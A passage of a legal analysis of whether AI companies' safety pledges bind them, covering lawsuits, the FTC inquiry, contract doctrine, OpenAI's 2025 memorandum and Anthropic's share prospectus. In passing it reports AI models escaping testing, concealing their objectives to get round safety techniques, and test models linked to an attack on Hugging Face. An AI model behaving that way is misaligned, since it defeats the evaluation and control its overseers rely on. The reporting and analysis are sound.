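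The suit seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The total would depend on how the court counted violations. Ten misleading statements would cost a defendant $25,000 if each was one violation. If the court instead counted one violation for each of 100,000 customers, the defendant would owe $250 million, far more than a single violation of SB 53's ban on false statements could cost. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

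Other states have focused on whether ChatGPT is safe for its users. Eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October (Katz, 2026, *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*). Texas alleges that the company marketed an undertrained product as reliable and safe (FOX 7 Austin, *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*). OpenAI replied that it had worked with experts to improve ChatGPT and build more safeguards. Florida accuses OpenAI of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). These states should find materiality easier to prove than California will, since users plainly care whether a product might harm them or their children.

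### The FTC's inquiry

The FTC opened an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the investigation covers alleged unfair or deceptive acts and potential harm to consumers.

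On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena. Citing a person familiar with the inquiry, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that each demand was more than 50 pages long and that the FTC had asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and details of privacy policies. The same person said the FTC planned to compel senior executives to testify.

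The FTC's request for marketing materials suggests that the inquiry covers safety statements, because investigators would need those materials to compare what the companies told customers with what they did. The FTC has not confirmed this. There is also no public sign that it has asked for old versions of the companies' safety frameworks, which it would need for a case about a changed pledge. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that the FTC confirmed the investigation but did not disclose whether it had found any violations.

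If the FTC finds deception, it can usually obtain an order but not a fine for a first violation of Section 5, so the immediate cost to the company may be small. The order could still restrain the company more than its own framework does, because the company can face civil penalties for violating the order and would have to ask the FTC before loosening the order's terms.

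## Contracts and settlements: who can enforce a promise

An FTC order can stop a company from loosening a promise, but only the FTC can seek such an order. Under contract law, anyone who received a promise and gave something for it can enforce it without proving that the company misled them, but readers of a safety pledge rarely meet both conditions. Two state attorneys general were in a stronger position in October 2025, when OpenAI made safety promises in return for their not opposing its restructuring.

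### Why a published pledge is rarely a contract

A contract normally requires a promise to an identifiable person or group and something given in return, which lawyers call consideration. A company that posts a safety pledge on its website addresses everyone and asks for nothing in return.

A company can create a contract through a public announcement if it invites people to do something. In *Carlill v. Carbolic Smoke Ball*, an English case of the 1890s, a company had advertised £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using its remedy as directed. A woman used it, fell ill and won the money. An AI company that advertises a reward for finding flaws in its safeguards may likewise owe it to a researcher who finds one. But a company that writes "we will not release a model above this threshold" has not invited anyone to do anything.

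A revision clause can also hinder enforcement by making the promise illusory. The California Supreme Court's *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000) quotes an example from Corbin's treatise on contracts, in which someone promises to do a thing "if I want to when the time arrives", which commits them to nothing. According to the treatise, however, a promise is illusory only if its words place no limit on the speaker's future conduct. A company that can drop a safeguard only after 30 days' notice has promised to keep it for at least 30 days.

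### Job security at Pacific Bell

*Asmus* concerned an employer that ended a promise of no fixed length. In 1986 Pacific Bell, a telephone company, offered job security to "all management employees who continue to meet our changing business expectations". It promised to retrain and reassign managers whose jobs it eliminated, and to maintain the policy "so long as there is no change that will materially affect" the achievement of its business plan.

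The chief executive warned managers in January 1990 that the policy might not survive. In October 1991 the company announced that the policy would end on 1 April 1992, because it wanted more flexibility to compete. It replaced the policy with a layoff scheme that included severance pay and better pensions. Sixty former managers sued, but 52 had signed away their claims. A federal judge ruled for the other eight. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, then asked the California Supreme Court whether an employer could end such a policy even though the stated condition had not occurred.

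The court answered yes, by four votes to three. The majority accepted that a policy like this can become a contract, because employees give their continued work in return. But since the employer created the policy alone, it can also end it alone, provided that:

- it has kept the policy for a reasonable time
- it gives employees reasonable notice
- it doesn't interfere with vested benefits, meaning those that employees have already earned, such as a pension

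Pacific Bell kept its job security policy for about six years and gave at least five months' formal notice before ending it. The majority found that no court had treated a private employer's promise of job security as a vested benefit.

The managers argued that a promise the company could cancel would be illusory. The majority disagreed, because Pacific Bell had to obey the policy while it was in force. The majority added that an unqualified right to change or end a contract would not be enforceable, but that limits such as fairness and reasonable notice are enough to keep the promise from being illusory.

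The majority held that a "so long as" condition fixes the length of a contract only if it refers to an ascertainable event. It thought nobody could reasonably measure whether changes in the economy or public policy had materially affected Pacific Bell's plans. The policy was therefore indefinite in length, and the condition didn't stop the company from ending it.

Chief Justice Ronald George, dissenting, pointed out that Pacific Bell had conceded that the condition had not occurred, and that a large company knows how to measure its own finances. Pacific Bell had assured managers when it issued the policy that the condition was not an "easy out". California courts had enforced vaguer terms, including a distribution agreement that lasted as long as the goods "find ready sale". In George's view, Pacific Bell could have changed the policy for new employees and paid existing ones to give up their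 rights. He objected that employers could now promise security to keep staff in good times and withdraw it in bad times, when employees would most need it.

George seems right about the condition, since Pacific Bell had called it "a specific economic standard" in an earlier brief. But the majority's answer settled the case. The Ninth Circuit applied that answer in its own decision in *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* and held that the company had been entitled to end the policy.

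Most of the other states that had considered the question agreed with the majority, but Arizona's supreme court did not. In *Demasse v. ITT* (1999), an employer had promised, in a handbook it reserved the right to amend, to lay off junior staff first. It changed the rule and laid off the plaintiffs ten days later. The Arizona court held that once such a promise has become part of an employment contract, the employer needs the employees' agreement to change it, and that merely continuing to work doesn't count as agreement.

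### What *Asmus* suggests for a safety pledge

A court might decline to extend *Asmus* beyond employment, but employees are probably the people best placed to use it against an AI company anyway, because their work can count as consideration. If a court found that a safety pledge of indefinite duration had become part of their contracts, the company would have to follow the pledge while it was in force but could later end it on reasonable notice.

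Anthropic's revision clause lets the company publish a change on the day it takes effect. An employee could argue that this is not reasonable notice, since Pacific Bell's managers had months of warning. Anthropic would probably reply that its safety policy was never a term of anyone's employment. Companies can strengthen that defence with express wording in their handbooks. The court that decided *Asmus* ruled on *Guz v. Bechtel* four months later. According to Knapp Petersen & Clarke's *California Supreme Court Bolsters At-Will Employment* (2001), that ruling made it difficult for employees to claim an implied promise of job security when the handbook expressly allows dismissal at will.

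The ruling also shows why a pledge needs a recognisable end. The majority accepted that a contract lasting until the end of "the present war" had a definite length, so the end need not be a calendar date. By that standard, a promise to keep a safeguard until Congress passes a named bill should be definite, but a promise to keep it until rivals are no longer "significantly" behind looks more like Pacific Bell's condition, and a court might let the company end it on notice.

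### When one side rewrites the terms

Companies often reserve the right to change their contracts with customers, but courts have sometimes refused to let them benefit from that right. In *Douglas v. US District Court* (2007), the court did not enforce the changes. Talk America, a long-distance telephone company, had added new charges, a ban on class actions, a requirement to arbitrate disputes and a clause applying New York law, according to Stanford CIS (2007). It posted the new terms on its website but didn't mail them to customers. ABA Journal's *Talk America Fails to Communicate* reports that Joe Douglas learned of the extra charges four years later and sued.

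A trial judge sent Douglas to arbitration, but the Ninth Circuit overturned the order. It reasoned that a revised contract is only an offer until the other side accepts it, and Douglas could not accept terms he didn't know about. Customers have no duty to keep checking a website for changes to their contract.

In a Texas case two years later, the problem was the revision clause. Cathryn Harris and other customers sued Blockbuster, a video rental company, for passing their rental choices to Facebook, which showed them to their friends. Blockbuster tried to force the customers into individual arbitration under terms they had accepted by ticking a box. But the terms also let Blockbuster change them "at any time, and at its sole discretion", with or without notice, and changes took effect as soon as it posted them.

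In *Harris v. Blockbuster Inc*, the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas held in 2009 that Blockbuster's arbitration provision was illusory because nothing prevented the company from changing it after a dispute had arisen and applying the new version to that dispute. Blockbuster had not tried to do this, but the court held that its power to do so was enough.

The court contrasted Blockbuster's terms with a Halliburton agreement that the Texas Supreme Court had upheld. Halliburton could not apply an amendment to a dispute it already knew about, and it could end the agreement only after ten days' notice. In his blog post *Stop Saying “We Can Amend This Agreement Whenever We Want”!* (2009), law professor Eric Goldman called the Blockbuster clause "industry-standard and entirely typical", which meant that many other companies were running the same risk.

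Both companies lost because they were trying to enforce their own terms against customers. A person suing over a safety pledge needs the promise to bind the company, so if a court decides that an "at any time" clause makes the pledge illusory, the company wins. The kind of broad clause that prevented Blockbuster from compelling arbitration could therefore protect an AI company.

*Douglas* is more useful to someone who already has a contract. If an AI company has agreed with a business customer to have outsiders test its models, it probably can't remove that duty by editing a web page the customer never sees. A company could also strengthen a safety pledge by borrowing from the limits in Halliburton's agreement and promising that no amendment will apply to a model it has already tested. None of the revision clauses in the twelve frameworks specifies whether amendments apply to such models.

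### Relying on a promise without a contract

A court can sometimes enforce a promise even if nobody gave anything in return. Under promissory estoppel, a person must generally show that the company made a clear promise, that they relied on it reasonably and foreseeably, and that they lost something as a result. The court may limit the award to that loss.

Suppose an engineer joins an AI company because it has promised to pause if its safeguards fall behind, and turns down a job that pays $50,000 a year more. Two years later the company withdraws the promise. She has lost $100,000 in pay, and to recover it she must prove that she chose the job because of the promise. A recruiter's email quoting the promise would help her case. A prominent revision clause would weaken it, because she could have seen that the promise might not last. Even if she won, a court would be much more likely to award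 her the $100,000 than to order the company to pause.

Business customers may have larger losses but a weaker claim. A hospital might spend $2 million building a service around a model because the developer promised outside testing. However, its contract with the developer probably includes a clause making the contract the whole agreement, which would make it hard to rely on a promise from a website. The hospital would do better to have the promise written into the contract, because the developer would then normally need the hospital's consent to change it.

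A donor can attach a condition to a gift, and the money given is the clearest evidence that someone relied on a promise. But few frontier AI companies depend on donations, and most of the people at risk from a catastrophe would be unable to show that they had relied on a company's promise.

### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and donated $38 million to it in its early years. In 2024 he sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman, alleging that they had broken a promise to keep it a nonprofit. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that he claimed breach of a charitable trust, arguing that he had given the money for charitable purposes. On this theory, the founders' assurances legally limited what OpenAI could do with his donations.

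OpenAI answered that Musk's donations carried no commitment to remain a nonprofit, and that he had at times pushed for a for-profit arm (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). The two sides submitted hundreds of pages of private emails, text messages and meeting notes, as well as Brockman's diaries.

On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury took about 90 minutes to find that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed his claims, so the trial did not settle who was right about the promise. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off dates for his three claims as August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021. The jurors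 found that any harm to him had come before those dates.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. The court does not appear to have ruled on an appeal as of early December 2026, so the case still sets no precedent on whether a founding statement can bind an AI company.

The time limit still matters when a company changes a promise gradually. OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and said the nonprofit would govern it. A donor who sued that year would have faced the objection that the nonprofit was still in charge, but waiting until the change was unmistakable risked missing the deadline to sue. An employee or customer could face the same difficulty if a company weakens a safety pledge over several versions.

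### The terms OpenAI accepted in October 2025

For a charity, the public doesn't have to depend on a donor for enforcement. Delaware law makes the state's attorney general the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries. In OpenAI's case, those beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in that state.

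OpenAI therefore had to deal with both attorneys general when it planned a restructuring that would have removed the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Under pressure from Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California, OpenAI kept the nonprofit in control. The business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. OpenAI signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) on 27 October 2025. The next day, Jennings announced that she would not object to the restructuring, subject to largely the same conditions.

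The main safety terms are:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit. A contract between the nonprofit and the company must give it an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security.
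- The committee can require safeguards, and can halt a release even where OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's. He may observe all of the company's board and committee meetings and receives the same information as its directors.
- OpenAI will continue to take measures to reduce the risks of AI to teenagers and others.

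The committee's power to halt a release should survive any rewrite of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, because that power doesn't come from the framework. But the memorandum doesn't stop OpenAI from loosening the framework's thresholds, so it would be up to the committee to object.

### Who can enforce the terms, and who can change them

In the California memorandum, unlike in a website pledge, OpenAI made its promises to a named official, who agreed in return not to object to the restructuring and stated in writing that he was relying on the promises.

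| | Ordinary website reservation | California memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Who received the promise | Readers in general | The attorney general |
| What the company got for it | Nothing from the reader | No objection to its restructuring |
| Who can end it | The company | OpenAI and the attorney general together, in writing |
| How long it lasts | Until the company changes its mind | No end date |
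| Notice of a change | Often none | 21 days for certain changes of control, mission or headquarters; "advance notice" for material changes to the committee's authority |
| Where disputes go | Usually not specified | The Superior Court in San Francisco |

The memorandum gives members of the public no right to enforce it. It also sets no penalty, so the attorney general would have to ask the court for a remedy, such as an order to restore the committee's powers. Jennings can act separately in Delaware. "I'll file a lawsuit if I have to file a lawsuit," she told Delaware Public Media (2025).

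OpenAI can change the arrangements the memorandum covers more easily than it can end the memorandum itself. The nonprofit must give California 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change in who controls the company, a change to the company's mission, or the loss of its own right to appoint directors. The notice must include all material facts, and the attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review it. But the memorandum gives him no express veto, so to stop a change he would have to persuade OpenAI or go to court.

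Some safety terms have weaker protection. The 21-day list doesn't expressly include an amendment that would let directors weigh profit against safety. California's text says the company's charter "contains" a ban on doing so, but OpenAI could argue that this only described the charter in October 2025 and didn't promise to keep the ban. Delaware's version is firmer, because directors "will be required" to consider only the mission, and Jennings must receive advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance. California is entitled to "promptly" receive material amendments to the contract that gives the committee its right of approval, but that may mean after they have taken effect.

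The memorandum also gives some legal weight to an older pledge. OpenAI agreed to publish the OpenAI Charter, which describes the principles it will use to carry out its mission. In the Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. But the memorandum identifies the Charter only by its web address. If OpenAI edited the page, the attorney general could argue that he had agreed to the version published in October 2025, a dispute that attaching a copy would have prevented.

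Finally, the memorandum depends on the officials who enforce it. A future attorney general could consent to end it, and its terms don't require a public hearing first.

### Has OpenAI kept its side?

When the terms appeared, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Some evidence has since emerged. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified at the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more information had delayed other models, and that it had met no pushback.

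Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers and advocates who opposed the restructuring, quotes this testimony and rates OpenAI's compliance with 20 terms as of September 2026. It lists only five as plainly met, including the committee's power to halt releases, and presumes compliance with eight more, mostly because there is no public sign of a breach. OpenAI has not published the contract that is supposed to give the committee its right of approval, so outsiders can't check what the committee may veto. The report found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company's safety decisions.

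They rate the duty to consider only the mission "potentially noncompliant" because of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it was not required. After the models crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed the tests three days later, shortly before the attack. This looks careless, but it would not easily prove a breach. The duty applies to directors, and the decisions may never have reached them. Even if they did, the attorney general would need minutes or messages showing that the directors had weighed commercial interests, because they could have considered only the mission and still misjudged the risk.

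The public nuisance and deception claims in Bonta's November 2026 lawsuit don't require such proof, and California could have made them against a company that had never signed a memorandum. The memorandum would matter more if OpenAI tried to remove the committee's power to halt a release, because the attorney general could then object to the change itself without having to show that it had misled or endangered anyone.

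## Anthropic's share prospectus: safety promises to investors

OpenAI's agreement with California lets one official enforce its safety terms. When a company sells shares to the public, far more people gain a legal claim, because buyers can sue over a false statement in the prospectus. Anthropic became the first frontier AI company to sell shares to the public when it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026.

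Anthropic had publicly filed its registration statement, which includes the prospectus, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 26 October. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries a standard revision clause: "The information in this preliminary prospectus is not complete and may be changed." Unlike the clause in a safety framework, this one stops applying before anyone can buy shares in reliance on the text. Anthropic could sell no shares until the registration took effect, and a court would judge the company by the version in force at that time. Anthropic can publish corrections later, but they don't change what it told the first buyers.

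### The same promises in two kinds of document

Anthropic publicly offers its mission as a reason to trust it. In its S-1, it defines a "Company Purpose" of developing advanced AI for humanity's benefit. The term appears 42 times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Anthropic also warns investors, "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose". This warning is consistent with the stated purpose, since a company can sincerely pursue an aim and fail.

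Until 2026 Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment, but when it released version 3.0 it called the policy "the voluntary framework we use to mitigate catastrophic risks". In the S-1 Anthropic warns investors that its business could suffer if AI progresses "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", as reported in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The 2023 policy prescribed a pause for almost exactly that situation.

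In his September essay, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. But in a draft of the prospectus that Reuters reviewed later that month, Anthropic described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as inherent to staying at the frontier (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). Anthropic also called safety work "resource-intensive" in the draft, and told investors that this work competes for limited funds with computing power and expensive staff, and that its returns are unclear.

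In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz concludes from the public version of the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow frontier AI development on its own, apart from admitting embedded evaluators. He thinks the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. The November training delay went further than an investor would have expected from his reading.

Anthropic's finances may make longer delays harder. In 2023 the company pledged to manage its money so that it could afford to pause. On 2 November 2026 it disclosed $895.4 billion in contractual obligations in an amendment to its S-1, according to the National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). Much of this is for computing power that Anthropic must pay for even if it doesn't use it. The company had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, which is plenty for a six-week delay.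 A pause long enough to stop revenue growth would be harder to afford, because Anthropic agreed to the payments expecting to grow.

The warnings fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, says in CBS News's *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that sprawling lists of risks are common. Lawyers include even remote dangers because leaving one out could prove expensive, so a warning doesn't mean the company expects the danger to occur. The warnings still help someone assess a pledge, because they show what the company declined to guarantee when a false guarantee could cost it money.

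### Liability for a false registration statement

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if a registration statement, when it took effect, misstated a material fact or was misleading because it left one out. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Buyers usually don't have to prove that they read the statement or that the company meant to deceive them. They do have to show that their shares were registered under that statement, which gets harder once other shares enter the market.

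Materiality should be easier to establish in a shareholder's case than in a consumer's, because a shareholder has money at stake if a safeguard fails. Anthropic warns that safety incidents could damage its reputation, bring regulation and "adversely affect our business", and a share buyer's lawyer could cite that warning as evidence of materiality.

Anthropic has almost no defence if a material statement in its prospectus was false. Its directors and the banks that sold the shares can escape liability by proving that they investigated reasonably and believed the statement was true. The banks, led by Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, were to share a $550 million fee, according to the Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). The need to prove a reasonable investigation gave them good reason to ask for evidence behind any firm safety claim, whereas nobody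 has to check a pledge before a company posts it on its website.

Damages depend on the share price. Anthropic and its founders sold 980 million shares at $83. If the price had halved to $41.50 by the time buyers sued, they could claim up to $41.50 a share, or about $40.7 billion in total. If Anthropic proved that a general fall in technology shares had caused half the loss, the maximum would drop to about $20.3 billion. Someone who paid $111.50 when trading opened could claim only for the fall below $83.

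Truist, a financial company, studied 32 of the biggest share offerings and found that more than half of the stocks fell by at least 50 per cent at some point in their first year, according to *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026), a CBS News report reposted by Ya Libnan. If Anthropic's shares fell that far, lawyers would look for false statements in its prospectus, including statements about safety.

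But if a safety claim is false and the price never falls below $83, buyers can recover nothing under Section 11. They must also sue within one year of when they discovered the falsehood, or should have discovered it, and within three years of the offering. In the cost model, Section 11 can make L very large for a false statement, but it adds little to the cost of honestly withdrawing a pledge later.

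### Risk factors and predictions

SEC rules require a company to explain the main risks of buying its shares. These "risk factors" also protect the company, because a buyer who was clearly warned of a danger can hardly complain that the company concealed it.

That protection fails if the company presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. Facebook warned investors that outsiders could misuse its users' data. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit let shareholders pursue a claim that this warning was misleading, because they alleged that Facebook already knew the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused such data. An AI company takes a similar risk if it writes that its models "could" break into other companies' systems when it knows they have done so. It could defend itself if it had already announced the break-ins, as Anthropic had announced its models' escapes from testing,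 because investors would have known about them.

A company's forecasts are harder to challenge than its statements of fact. In 1995 Congress created a safe harbour that protects a listed company's forecast if the company labels it as one and attaches meaningful warnings. The safe harbour doesn't cover initial public offerings. A company going public has no public record of forecasts that investors can compare with results, and it has a strong incentive to be optimistic when it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic therefore could not use the safe harbour for its prospectus, although it can for most forecasts it makes as an established listed company.

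It can still rely on an older, judge-made doctrine called "bespeaks caution". In a 1993 case about bonds for the Trump Taj Mahal casino, the prospectus had stated a belief that the casino would earn enough to pay its debts. It didn't, and the bondholders sued. The Third Circuit upheld the dismissal because the prospectus had warned specifically about the casino's size, its lack of operating history and the competition it faced. A general warning that investments can lose money would not have been enough.

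Some of Anthropic's warnings are specific in this way. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the company told investors that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". This warning includes a cause as well as a consequence. Anthropic's assurance that it works to reduce catastrophic risks but may not succeed is much more general, and would protect it less against a claim about a particular failure.

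The doctrine covers only predictions. If a company falsely wrote that it monitored every training run, a warning about the future would not protect that statement.

### Codes of conduct as puffery

Anthropic's website and its executives' essays are not part of the registration statement, but investors can sue over them under Rule 10b-5, the general ban on securities fraud. They have to prove that the company knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. For a widely traded share, courts presume that the price reflected the company's public statements, so an investor who never read the Responsible Scaling Policy might still have a claim over a false statement in it.

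Most claims based on ethical promises have failed. In *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), shareholders sued after the company's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned over breaches of its standards of conduct. They argued that by publishing and praising those standards, Hewlett-Packard had implied that he obeyed them. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, treating such a code as an aspiration rather than a guarantee that everyone follows it. It also noted that the SEC's rules had effectively required the company to publish a code. If every breach of a code were securities fraud, companies would have a reason to write less demanding codes.

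*Singh v. Cigna* (2019) concerned an insurer that stressed the importance of compliance and integrity in its code of ethics. Cigna also wrote in its annual reports that it had policies and procedures for following the rules of Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans. Regulators then found serious failings and barred it from enrolling new Medicare customers. The Second Circuit considered the code plain puffery. It found the annual reports too general and tentative to mislead, partly because Cigna had described the rules as complex and changing.

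The Second Circuit had reached the opposite result in *Meyer v. Jinkosolar* (2014), which included claims over a prospectus. Jinkosolar, a Chinese solar panel maker, had described its pollution-control equipment and the environmental teams on duty at its factory 24 hours a day. Shareholders alleged that the equipment was already failing to prevent serious pollution. The court let their suit proceed because a company that describes its precautions in such detail may mislead investors if it does not disclose that they are not working.

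On the same basis, an AI safety statement is likely to be actionable if it describes a particular present or past practice or result that an investigator could check against records. For example, Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page lists three channels through which staff can raise safety concerns, one of them anonymous. In September, the company also announced that about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. The table applies the distinction to statements from the company's website, announcements and offering documents.

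| Anthropic's statement | Probable treatment | What a shareholder would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| It is "a deeply values-driven organization" | Puffery | Hardly any evidence could prove it false |
| It believes the market will reward trustworthy AI | Opinion | Its leaders didn't believe this, or left out facts that undercut it |
| AI progress could outrun its safeguards | Warning | This had already happened, and investors hadn't been told |
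| Staff have an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its safety policy | Fact | The channel did not exist, or exposed the people who used it |
| About 6 per cent of research computing went to safety in the sample week | Fact | The true share was materially lower |

The row on opinions reflects *Omnicare* (2015), in which the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not false just because it turns out to be wrong. The opinion can still mislead if the speaker leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. A company that wrote "we believe our safeguards are adequate" after its own experts had advised the opposite could be liable, even if its chief executive disagreed with the experts.

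Vague language about revisions, like vague language about values, is safe for a company because it is hard to prove false. Anthropic writes that it has "continued to refine" its policy, and a shareholder would struggle to disprove this because loosening a rule can be a refinement. A statement that no revision had lowered a safeguard would tell investors more but would be riskier for Anthropic.

### What public benefit status adds

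Like OpenAI's business, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires its directors to weigh shareholders' interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the company's stated public benefit. Anthropic defines that benefit as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good.

The duty lets directors put safety ahead of profit but rarely forces them to. A court will accept their decision if they were informed, had no personal conflict of interest, and chose something that a person of sound judgement might approve. Directors could probably defend either keeping or dropping a costly safeguard. They would need to show that they had considered the public benefit, which would be harder if the minutes recorded only the effect on sales.

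People outside the company cannot sue to enforce the balance, even if its conduct endangers them. Shareholders can sue if together they own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, if the company is listed, at least 2 per cent or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

Anthropic's market value at the end of its first day of trading was about $1.3 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Two per cent of that is $26 billion, so the lower $2 million test applies. At the closing price of $97.17, shareholders would need 20,583 shares to meet it, or about 21 each for a thousand people. At the same valuation, listing lowered the threshold by a factor of 13,000. It made holding enough shares to sue on the mission's behalf affordable for employees or a campaign group, even though many people feared that listing would weaken the mission.

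Shareholders who think Anthropic spends too much on safety have the same right to sue. Either side would face the same deferential test, which Delaware courts have had few chances to apply.

Delaware law also requires the company to report to shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring progress toward them. Anthropic could therefore change its safety policy and then assess itself against the new version, as long as the report wasn't misleading.

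### The founders' share and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

The shares on sale to the public carry votes but no prospect of control. Anthropic has five classes:

- Class A, which trades on Nasdaq, has one vote per share.
- Class N, held mainly by business partners, has the same economic rights but normally no votes.
- Class F is a single share held by a company that belongs to the seven founders. It always carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of some directors.
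- Class T belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) and elects the other directors, who form a majority of the board.
- Class E gives employees votes on certain limited matters.

The last three have no economic rights, so their holders gain nothing from those shares when profits rise. The founders' share lasts until about three years after fewer than three founders remain at the company.

The board can change the Responsible Scaling Policy without a vote by any of these classes, so control over the policy depends on who controls the board. According to an Associated Press report published by Boston 25 News, the LTBT elects three of the seven directors. The other shareholders elect another three, with the founders holding a majority of the votes. The LTBT nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of a board committee that the founders are expected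 to control.

If Amodei proposed loosening a safety rule, and the three directors elected with the founders' votes supported him while the LTBT's three directors objected, the seventh director would decide. If that director sided with Amodei, the change would pass four to three, and the LTBT could not replace the director without the committee's agreement. If the director sided with the LTBT's three, the change would fail, and the founders could not remove the director on their own. Directors are supposed to use their own judgement, so real votes may not divide this way, but the LTBT's "majority" is less secure than it sounds. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees acting together can overrule the LTBT.

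Anthropic argues, with some justification, that the structure protects its mission from financial pressure. Even a fund that bought every Class A share could not elect a board that would scrap the safety policy. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that Twitter's directors would have had to accept Elon Musk's high offer even if they had thought him the wrong owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation can consider more than the price, and the founders' votes make a hostile takeover of Anthropic nearly impossible anyway.

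The other reading is that Anthropic has kept the right to decide whether it is keeping its promises. Its directors decide how to balance shareholders' interests against public benefit and how to measure that benefit, and outside investors can't remove most of them. *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that the company warns that shareholders may find it difficult to replace directors and managers. Gadinis points out that the Long-Term Benefit Trust can't determine everyday decisions and may be unable to remove a majority of the board.

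The second reading seems more accurate for safety policy, because the pressure to loosen a rule need not come from outside investors. Amodei and his colleagues may decide that a rule helps less careful rivals, as they did with the promise to pause. The structure was built mainly for cases where shareholders want to abandon the mission and the founders do not. When the founders want a change, the main obstacles are the LTBT's three directors and whoever holds the seventh seat.

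### The stock-market debut

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, 34 per cent above the offer price, and closed 17 per cent above it. The offering and a private sale of shares to other companies together raised more than $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Investors bought the shares even though they could have read that the technology might threaten humanity and that the company might not achieve its purpose.

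The share price is weak evidence of what investors think of safety pledges. An investor might have paid $97 because the pledges make a disaster less likely, because Anthropic had left itself free to change them, or without considering them at all. The price also reflects expectations about revenue, computing costs and interest rates. Lukas Muehlbauer of IPOX, a research firm, told the Khaleej Times that some buyers may not have wanted to miss a rare chance to own part of a leading AI company. By one estimate, funds that track share indexes could buy up to 30 per cent of the shares on offer by the end of the year, and these funds buy whatever the index contains.

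Other news also had a large effect on Anthropic's valuation in the weeks before the debut. In early October, prospective buyers valued the company at up to $2 trillion. They lowered their estimates after a briefing on its finances, and lowered them again, to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion, after the Nasdaq 100 index fell 6.4 per cent in a day. On the first day of trading, the shares fell about 13 per cent between the opening and the close, with no reported change to any safety promise.

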